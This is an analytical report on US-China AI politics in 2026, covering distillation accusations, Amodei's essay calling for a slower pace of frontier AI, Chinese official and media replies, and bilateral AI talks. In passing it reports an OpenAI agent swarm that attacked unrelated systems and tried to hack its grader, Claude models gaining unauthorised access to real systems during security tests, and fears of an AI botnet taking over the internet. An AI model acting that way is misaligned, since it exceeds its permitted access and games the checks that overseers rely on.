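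Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said at the opening of the Beijing workshop in September that conflict and instability would grow if the world allowed "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" to monopolise AI resources. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reports that he also warned of AI making "the rich richer and the strong stronger". He wanted developing countries to gain the skills to develop AI themselves rather than depend on one-way aid.

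Li Qiang had already mentioned companies in 2025, when he warned of an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). When Liu used similar words seven weeks later, he was repeating an idea the head of the UN had endorsed. This helps China with governments that dislike the power of American technology companies but do not want to quarrel with the United States.

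The wider charge also fits the technology better than the old charge did. A government decides who may buy a chip, but the developer of a closed model usually decides who may use it, at what price and for what purpose. A few companies control Chinese AI too. Beijing answers that these companies publish their weights, which is a good answer as long as they keep doing so.

### The June cut-off

In June, US limits cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, exposing a weakness of closed models. Customers use these models over the internet while they run on the developer's computers, so access can end at once. Chips already bought and models already downloaded keep working after a government bans further sales. Foreign companies that had built their products on Anthropic's best model had to find another.

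The limits applied to foreigners in general, whereas Washington had aimed its chip controls mainly at China. The limits were therefore the most direct support since the short-lived chip caps of January 2025 for the weakest of Beijing's three complaints, that AI's benefits were being kept from the rest of the world. Neither Lin nor Liu mentioned Anthropic in their reported remarks, so it is only an inference that they had the cut-off in mind when they spoke of blockades and a handful of enterprises.

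Washington could defend the limits on security grounds, because very capable models can help an attacker find flaws in software. That defence is hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's wish to sell American AI to the world. Foreign governments that saw the limits take effect had a new reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, and the best open-weight models were Chinese.

### The distillation accusations

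The dispute over distillation began with companies. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It called these exchanges attacks and a risk to national security, and used them to argue for controls on chip exports. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay that puts the Chinese case in detail, traces how the dispute then spread:

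- In early April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft to work on safety.
- On 22 April a committee of the House of Representatives approved several export control bills, one of them called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.
- On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China. He accepted that legitimate distillation was an essential part of AI development.
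- The State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise the matter with other governments, according to a cable that Reuters saw.

Competing companies had set up the Frontier Model Forum for safety research and were now using it to defend themselves against Chinese rivals. They may have had good reasons, but this gives Beijing a useful example, and officials who already suspect that talk of safety serves commercial ends will remember it.

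On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their joint advisory. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) describes it as more detailed than earlier accusations. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The developers allegedly broke the American companies' terms of use by sending requests through several routes to get around restrictions. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

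These are specific claims about conduct that the American companies' account records could support or refute. The claim about the government is much weaker, because a state can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it.

The American case also leaves out how much the copying helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's figure produced 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 16 billion tokens. That is a tiny share of the trillions that developers use in a large model's initial training, but a big collection for the later stage, in which they teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. Distillation could therefore have helped Chinese laboratories considerably without explaining most of what their models can do. The Fudan essay argues that design methods such as DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which reduces the computing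 a model needs to handle long texts, cannot come from another model's answers.

On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". If that were true, distillation would threaten American leadership less than the advisory implied.

American officials also said little about how their own companies obtained training data. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it had downloaded for training. The Fudan essay quotes Musk's reply to the February accusation, in which he asked how anyone dared steal what Anthropic had stolen. Courts have not clearly decided whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes intellectual property, so "theft" is for now a political description of what may be a breach of contract.

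### The reply of 9 September

The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said they were further proof of "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power. In the Chinese text carried by the Hong Kong China News Agency, which has its fullest argument, the ministry said distillation helps to close the development gap and brings AI to more people in developing countries. It accused Washington of wanting America to win alone rather than humanity to win together.

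The ministry defended the technique, which Kratsios and Anthropic had already accepted as legitimate. It did not mention the alleged use of fraudulent accounts, disguised routes or shared subscriptions in either the Chinese text or Xinhua's English report. If those allegations are false, a specific denial would have been the obvious answer.

Its charge of double standards is only partly fair. The ministry said that some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, but it did not name them. The best-known American case in the Fudan essay is the coding tool Cursor, which in March released a model without at first mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had released for others to build on, which is different from distillation. Anthropic had not given the Chinese laboratories any such permission. The essay's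 academic examples, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, are closer parallels, because their developers trained them on material from OpenAI's models.

The link between distillation and computing power is stronger than it looks. A laboratory that is short of chips can save some of the computing power needed for training by learning from a model that someone else has already trained. If Washington stops distillation, its chip controls become more effective. The ministry still exaggerated when it spoke of a computing monopoly. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research told Zheng that many advanced chips still reached China through the grey market and that Chinese companies could rent more through foreign cloud services. But the same report describes continuing shortages that limit how quickly those companies can serve more users. The complaint about chips therefore has more substance than a claim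 that the United States monopolises good models.

Chinese arguments about distillation are also in tension. The Fudan essay plays down its importance to show that Chinese progress is home-grown, and Mao Ning said on the same day as the ministry's reply that China's AI came from "technological self-reliance". The ministry said that distillation mattered to every country's AI industry and accused Washington of attacking it to suppress competition. Both could be true if distillation is helpful but not decisive, as the size of Anthropic's figure also suggests.

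Despite its threat of countermeasures, the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on equal terms. It recalled that the two presidents had agreed in May to hold official talks on AI.

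## September 2026: the Chinese answer to a US call for slower AI development

On 12 September 2026, three days after China's commerce ministry answered the distillation accusations, Dario Amodei called in an essay for the AI industry to slow down and for Washington to tighten its controls on China. China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September by condemning "fear-mongering", and said the next day that countries should keep AI from getting out of control. The charge of hegemony came from state media and the scholars they interviewed, and does not appear in the ministry's reported remarks on the essay.

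### What Amodei proposed

In January, Amodei still thought that slowing AI was practically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026) recalls this in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, which introduces Amodei's essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind.

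One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

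He proposed "pacing", by which he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had done so. He wrote that this did not mean halting training. The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for its competitors.
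- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, and would have to find ways of verifying it.

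Puel calls Anthropic's own measures modest, but notes that no laboratory had previously promised to act alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same day that he agreed with Amodei and would also admit independent evaluators (post reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Altman's post did not mention chips or China, and Musk's reply did not specify which parts of the long essay he meant. The endorsements are therefore poor evidence that all three men wanted tighter controls on China.

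*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that it would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead in AI. Amodei feared that Chinese projects would take safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concluded that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead.

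This rule connects the slowdown to the chip controls. If American laboratories are six months ahead and Chinese laboratories keep to their own pace, the Americans can delay reaching a given level of ability by up to six months and still get there first. If controls extend the lead to a year, they can delay by up to a year. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Chinese companies were releasing models close behind the American frontier, so the existing lead probably could not provide that much time. The United States would have to hold China back or persuade it to slow down too, and Amodei proposed both.

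He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, as Stan reported. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation and better protection against the theft of model weights. The Global Times quotes his estimate that these measures "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, the period when he expected AI to matter most in geopolitics. But he accepted that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

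His company, Anthropic, had already urged policymakers in a paper on possible futures for 2028 to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation so that democracies could secure a "commanding lead". The September essay added a proposal to use some of that lead for safety.

### The foreign ministry's two answers

The most authoritative Chinese answers came from Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, at regular briefings. (The commerce ministry's remark about "technological hegemony" came before the essay and was about distillation.)

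On Monday 14 September Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and were in nobody's interest. He wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

The English word "fear-mongering" does not convey an ambiguity in Guo's remark. In Xinhua's Chinese report, he objected to people "spreading threat narratives of all kinds" (散播各种威胁叙事), which could mean stories about the threat from AI or from China. Accounts of the question he was answering also differ. Xinhua's Chinese report mentions calls by Altman and Musk to slow AI down, and its headline refers to "AI threat narratives". The Global Times wrote that the question was about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. ABC News' *Beijing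 hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the remark as a reply to the proposed restrictions on China.

The ministry was dismissing a safety warning if Guo meant stories about AI, but if he meant stories about China, it was defending the country's reputation without addressing how dangerous AI might be.

His answer on 15 September makes the second meaning more likely. A reporter asked about the American calls for a slowdown and how China assessed the risks. Guo replied that because AI was developing at an "incredible speed", it was all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and prevent it from "getting out of control". He said that China took AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, repeating a phrase from Xi's July speech in Shanghai, and he pointed to a new edition of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *AI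 development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports the exchange. A spokesperson who repeats the leader's wording is probably giving a settled position, and it would be strange for the ministry to mock a danger the day before accepting it, though it may simply have softened its line overnight.

Guo also called for "true multilateralism", a stock phrase for decisions made by all countries together, preferably at the United Nations. He said that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions on its own. This is a fair objection to the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies from democratic countries would agree on limits among themselves, but a weaker one to the third step, which depends on governments negotiating with China. Guo did not say whether China would accept a slower pace if everyone agreed to it at the UN.

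### What the state media added

The Global Times responded on 13 September, before the ministry did, with the commentary that accused Amodei of producing a "Cold War playbook", or "Cold War script" (冷战剧本). The Straits Times called it an editorial, but it is only five paragraphs long. Beijing Daily's account on the Sina news site republished it the same afternoon, crediting the Global Times.

The writer said that under the plan, Washington would first put a stranglehold on China to widen the gap, then offer conditional talks on slowing down together. This is a harsh but recognisable summary of Amodei's proposals. The writer added that the real purpose was to preserve Washington's "monopoly hegemony" in advanced technology and keep China out of global AI governance, and compared the plan to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative. But the writer also accepted that rapid progress had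 brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and called this a problem for all humanity, which foreign readers who saw only the phrase about the Cold War would have missed.

The paper then published four reports in five days, and the argument changed from one to the next.

The first, early on 14 September, counted twelve mentions of China in the essay and focused on commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the paper that Anthropic was losing ground to Chinese open-source models on cost and performance, and wanted to restrict Chinese companies to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies had strong incentives to make AI seem more dangerous than it was, because a company that controls a technology of national importance is worth more. He still thought people should take the long-term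 risks seriously.

Late the same day, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) gave more space to safety. It listed recent American disclosures, including Anthropic's admission on 9 September that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in four incidents during security tests. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that Washington's concern with containing China risked pushing safety aside. He added that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". This was the best argument in the series, because Xin accepted that the danger was real and explained why rivalry would make it worse.

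Two days later the Global Times also criticized opponents of a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had said a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who thought Johnson and Amodei wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that officials were defending hegemony openly while companies hoped to slow their competitors. He predicted that no company would really slow down.

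Ma's account makes the charge of defending hegemony nearly impossible to test, because it applies the charge both to Americans who want faster AI development and to those who want it slower. Both camps say they want to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about whether American laboratories should accept limits, which a safety agreement would have to settle.

The report of 18 September, which the paper called an investigation, contains most of the financial evidence. It cites reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell $100 billion of shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and notes that Amodei published his essay the day after those plans became public. It lists deals for computing power worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion of commitments to Amazon over ten years, and payments of about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. The SpaceX payments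 come to about $15 billion a year, so Musk was endorsing a plan by one of his company's large customers. The Global Times did not make this point and described the three men as fierce rivals.

The scholars quoted in this report may not be independent of the newspaper. Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the Global Times that China had "long ceased to be a variable that can be 'excluded'" and called it the most open supplier in the global AI ecosystem. The unsigned commentary of 13 September had used almost the same words in Chinese. Wang may have repeated a line he had read or helped to write the earlier piece, or an editor may have reworded his quotation. In any case, the two articles should not count as separate opinions.

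Other Chinese papers had used much of this language before the essay or on related subjects. In Science and Technology Daily on 8 July, Hu Dingkun wrote that Washington was restricting the release of its best models under the banner of "safety". He cited the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models on 12 June, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. A signed China Daily article on the same limits made the Cold War comparison. Chinese commentators therefore already had an argument that safety was a pretext, which they could apply to Amodei's proposed slowdown.

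### The argument, premise by premise

Together, the state-media articles argue that the American call for slower AI development is a way to preserve technological hegemony rather than a serious attempt to make AI safe.

| Premise | Standing |
|---|---|
| The plan would restrict China's access to chips, computing power and American models. | Amodei's essay confirms it. |
| Amodei wants the restrictions to widen the American lead. | The essay confirms it. |
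| Democratic countries would set the first rules without China. | The essay mostly confirms it, though Amodei wants to negotiate with China as well. |
| Leading American companies would profit from the plan. | Inference, and a plausible one. |
| Those companies do not intend to slow down themselves. | Inference about the future, with some evidence on each side. |
| The warnings of danger are therefore a cover for self-interest. | An argument from motive, which does not follow from the rest. |

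The first two premises are enough to show that the plan would help the United States stay ahead. Amodei published his intentions, so there is no need to guess at them. A plan to slow China's progress for three to five years is a good example of technological hegemony as China uses the term, whatever the reason behind it.

The claim about profit rests on ordinary economics. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan, told the Global Times that large companies can afford audits and safety tests but newcomers cannot, so new rules would slow competitors more than the leaders. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry obtains rules that protect it. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, accused Amodei of this. The costs of the first step would fall on frontier companies, which reduces its effect on small firms, but some Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier to be the competitors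 Liu had in mind.

The claim that American companies will not slow down has less support. The Global Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, but that was within a week of the essay. Anthropic's contracts for computing power show that it expected to grow, but not how fast it meant to improve its models, since a company also needs chips to serve customers and test for safety. Amodei had also said that pacing did not mean an end to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists voluntary actions by Anthropic, so Ma's prediction was at least too confident.

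The argument wrongly treats a suspect motive as evidence against the danger, since people can profit from a warning that is true. The Global Times said on 18 September that the US call reflected an "ulterior motive" rather than altruistic concern about safety. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that capital used to protect its interests.

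Motive matters when a warning rests only on the speaker's word, which is a reason to discount Amodei's forecast about the botnet. It matters much less for the incident behind the forecast, because that happened at a competitor's laboratory and METR investigated it. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into other people's systems could serve as boasting, as Liu Shaoshan's theory would suggest, but it also invites lawsuits and tighter regulation, which is a risk for a company about to sell shares.

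Amodei may have timed the essay to answer his own staff, to prepare investors, or both. Four days before he published it, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, posted widely read warnings about the speed of AI development (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

The Global Times treated Anthropic's conflict of interest as a reason to doubt the slowdown itself, but the Western critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, treats it as a reason for public regulation. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He does not think AI companies should be trusted to police themselves. But he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and calls the existing competition among a few barely regulated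 companies a recipe for the worst outcomes.

The paper was also selective with its Western sources. It reported that The Atlantic had "raised similar questions" about Amodei, but the passage it quoted only describes what sceptics and supporters of faster development think of him.

### How each side could answer

Amodei's best reply is that the United States needs a lead because, if American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones do not, the dangerous models will still arrive, only a little later and from companies that no outside evaluator can inspect. On this view, the chip controls are part of the safety plan because they give careful laboratories time they would otherwise lose to a competitor. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, makes the related argument that any American pause needs reciprocal Chinese restraint.

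He could add that the first step binds Anthropic whatever China does, and that many Americans who care most about beating China disliked the plan. President Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces", and Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes the opposite view of the plan from Beijing. If the plan were only a device for American dominance, one would expect people who want that dominance to like it more.

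A weakness of this reply is that it can justify restrictions on China indefinitely, since a larger lead would always give more time for safety. As the lead grows, Washington also needs Chinese consent less, so it could easily postpone the second half of the plan.

Beijing's best reply would accept that the danger is real but object to the order of Amodei's plan, which would weaken China's position for several years and also ask it for an agreement. A Chinese negotiator would arrive with fewer AI chips and less bargaining power, and would have to trust the US to accept equal limits just after widening its lead. The head of a leading Chinese laboratory could make the same proposal in reverse, urging Beijing to withhold critical minerals until China was well ahead, slow down by no more than the size of its lead, and then invite America to discuss safety. Washington would probably decline that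 invitation, even if it thought the safety concerns were genuine.

Chinese officials could also use Amodei's evidence against him. He wrote that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (alignment means making an AI system do what people intend). But the agents that frightened him belonged to OpenAI, and he acknowledged less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents do not show that Chinese laboratories are safer, but they undermine the assumption that American leadership offers protection, and they support Xin Qiang's point that the winner of the race would still face the risks.

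Bauschard, an American writer who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, finds the same problem in Amodei's essay. He argues that Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but then, when discussing China, treats AI as a weapon that governments will control and use against each other.

In Beijing's September reply, Guo spoke of laws, ethical rules and the UN, but did not propose any limit on the speed of frontier development, in China or elsewhere. The demand for talks on equal terms therefore leaves open what the talks would be about. Even so, the objection about sequence is strong, and someone who fully accepted Amodei's warning could share it.

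Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, went further and told the Global Times that seeking cooperation while restricting China was contradictory. That overstates the problem, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban while building weapons to use against each other. Rivals can agree on limits, but they do so more readily when each expects to keep a tolerable position afterwards.

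### Chinese technologists

On 13 September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, published a blog post that soon spread widely. Liu wrote it when DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model, and discussed how people would live alongside machines much more capable than themselves. Irene Zhang (2026) translates long passages of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

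Liu, a Chinese engineer, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips carry out a model's calculations efficiently. He expected AI to match his skill within a year. He kept going because he thought that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". Amodei, an American chief executive, gave a very similar reason in January for thinking a slowdown impossible.

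They disagreed about who should have the results. Liu imagined either communism or a world like that of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control most resources and everyone else makes do with feeble AI. He trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to prevent the second future, and said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang rightly calls the comparison abhorrent, though she suspects that Liu saw it as a fair response to Amodei's accusations against China. Liu proposed making the best models cheap and open to everyone.

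Liu worried that a few companies would monopolize the benefits of AI and leave everyone else out. His complaint draws little on Chinese diplomacy, and he did not ask for China to have a seat in rule-making or for Washington to sell more chips. Some Americans share his concern. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom the Global Times quoted from a BBC report, accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate economic power in Anthropic.

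Comments under the post and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, websites popular with Chinese engineers, were overwhelmingly supportive. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. Prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered Liu sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

People who comment on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, and censorship limits what they can write. Liu cut short a passage about communism because he feared censors would block it. His anger is still better evidence of private feeling than a professor's quotation in the Global Times, because he volunteered it at some risk. It also matters more for safety than most official statements, because an agreement to slow down would need engineers like him to cooperate with inspectors and believe the limits had a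 purpose.

### How the two sides misread each other

Zhang thinks many Chinese readers cannot believe how sincere the Americans are. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's outlook to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. She said Amodei believes in liberal democracy, expects AI to multiply national power, and therefore wants democracies to dominate AI. The man was baffled and asked whether that was really all.

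Zhang says political analysts in Beijing try to explain what American leaders do by studying company accounts and opinion polls and by looking for a coordinated plot against China. She thinks these methods are reasonable but often miss the convictions of the people involved and the quarrels among them. Fudan University published a critique of an earlier Amodei essay along these lines, noting that his proposals "overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests". This is correct but explains less than the critic seems to think. Qi's article, which presents Johnson and Amodei as secretly on the same side, is a clearer example of missing a quarrel.

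If Zhang is right that Amodei is sincere, the correction would not reassure Beijing. Sincerity makes Amodei more believable about the danger of AI, but also about wanting to keep China behind. Someone who thinks the survival of democracy depends on staying ahead of China will be much harder to bargain with than a businessman protecting only his market share, who might drop the subject of China once his shares had sold. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China", and there is no good reason to doubt him.

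Americans can also misjudge Chinese readers. A freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that it was unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats. Although the writer concedes that the study covered public opinion and not leaders, who often negotiate with people they have insulted, the public in this case includes the engineers who were reading Liu's post.

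Bauschard worries that Chinese leaders might see a wide American lead, which Amodei regards as a safety margin, as a sign that they have little time left to act. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were about to build human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American programme first. Nobody can say how likely that is. But Chinese state media had told their readers within a day what the lead was for, and Amodei's plan depends on China waiting for several years while that lead grows.

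## May to December 2026: government talks and new chip restrictions

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Over the same period, the US government barred Chinese AI from federal civilian agencies and restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Chinese ministries attacked both measures, but English-language reports of their replies do not contain the word "hegemony", which the commerce ministry had used in early September.

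### May: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology.

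News of the AI agreement came from other sources. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed a new AI dialogue on CNBC during the visit, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University report by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), states that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI".

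The Tsinghua report also calls this a "resumption", which is more accurate because Chinese and American officials had first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. Trump confirmed on 23 July that his government would hold AI talks too. Asia Times reports that he added, "whoever wins that race is probably going to win".

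Xiao Qian, who wrote the opening essay of the Tsinghua report, complained that Washington treated too much of AI governance as "technological containment or ideological competition". This is a mild version of the hegemony charge, and Xiao was harsher about Anthropic in the Global Times in September. The difference in tone may be due to the audience. Xiao's Tsinghua centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, so the June report was partly for American colleagues.

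### September: two versions of one text

Bessent and Chinese officials met the weekend before the Washington summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations. At the White House on 24 September, Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese readout quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

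Both governments then published their results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also contains the Chinese text.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The countries "established" a dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of one |
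| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that negotiators must have settled the wording together. The most visible difference is the name. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The term usually means AI far beyond human ability, but it is also Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" throughout, and Xinhua was still doing so in November. The name is a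 minor matter, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious when one government reports what both have agreed.

Xiao explains that an incident channel could help if an AI system breaks into a foreign network, because the victim may not be able to tell a malfunction from an attack and may retaliate. A quick message could prevent that, provided the victim believes it. Berkowitz points out that neither government had said what would count as an incident or what it would have to report. Until they did, each could decide for itself whether to admit that one of its laboratories had lost control of a model.

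The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Asia Times reports that before the summit, the Shandong columnist Chen Xia predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on chips. This was close to what happened. Chen also said Washington would use the talks to push through global rules that would hold other countries back. The September texts do not support this, since they contain no rules.

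Beijing did get some language about its standing. According to the Chinese text, the relationship will rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House had used only "fairness and reciprocity" in May, and its September fact sheet was titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity". Both governments wanted a fair exchange, but "respect" mattered more to Beijing because in Chinese diplomacy the word usually includes treating China as an equal and accepting its political system.

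### Why Beijing wanted to talk

Chinese officials were privately afraid of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a pre-summit Bloomberg report that officials saw it as a potential cyber weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary use. In one assessment, Mythos wrote working attack code on the first attempt more than 83% of the time.

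Chinese companies have no access to the model, so they cannot use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them. This gives Chinese officials a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to complain about exclusion from American models. Washington cut off foreign access in June to reduce the danger of such attacks, but the cut-off made this problem worse.

The account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, so it is weaker evidence than a published statement. But it fits Xi's September request for joint action against misuse. It also makes it harder to argue that Beijing considers all American warnings about AI propaganda, since Chinese officials seem to have believed at least one.

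The same sources said that officials wanted a "win-win" tone for the talks but were also preparing for them to go badly. They were drafting sanctions on American AI companies, or a plan to add the companies to a restricted entity list, in case Washington acted first. Anthropic does no business in China, so penalizing it would be mostly symbolic. Beijing could also retaliate in other ways, as it did in June when it placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a blacklist.

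The two governments were bargaining over trade as well as AI. The leaders' meetings in May and September produced a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Chinese officials therefore had reasons unrelated to dangerous models to keep the relationship calm.

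### The chip rule of 19 November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the AI dialogue would let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department filed a new rule on AI chips. It was written "by and at the direction of" Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury also led the American side of the talks. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

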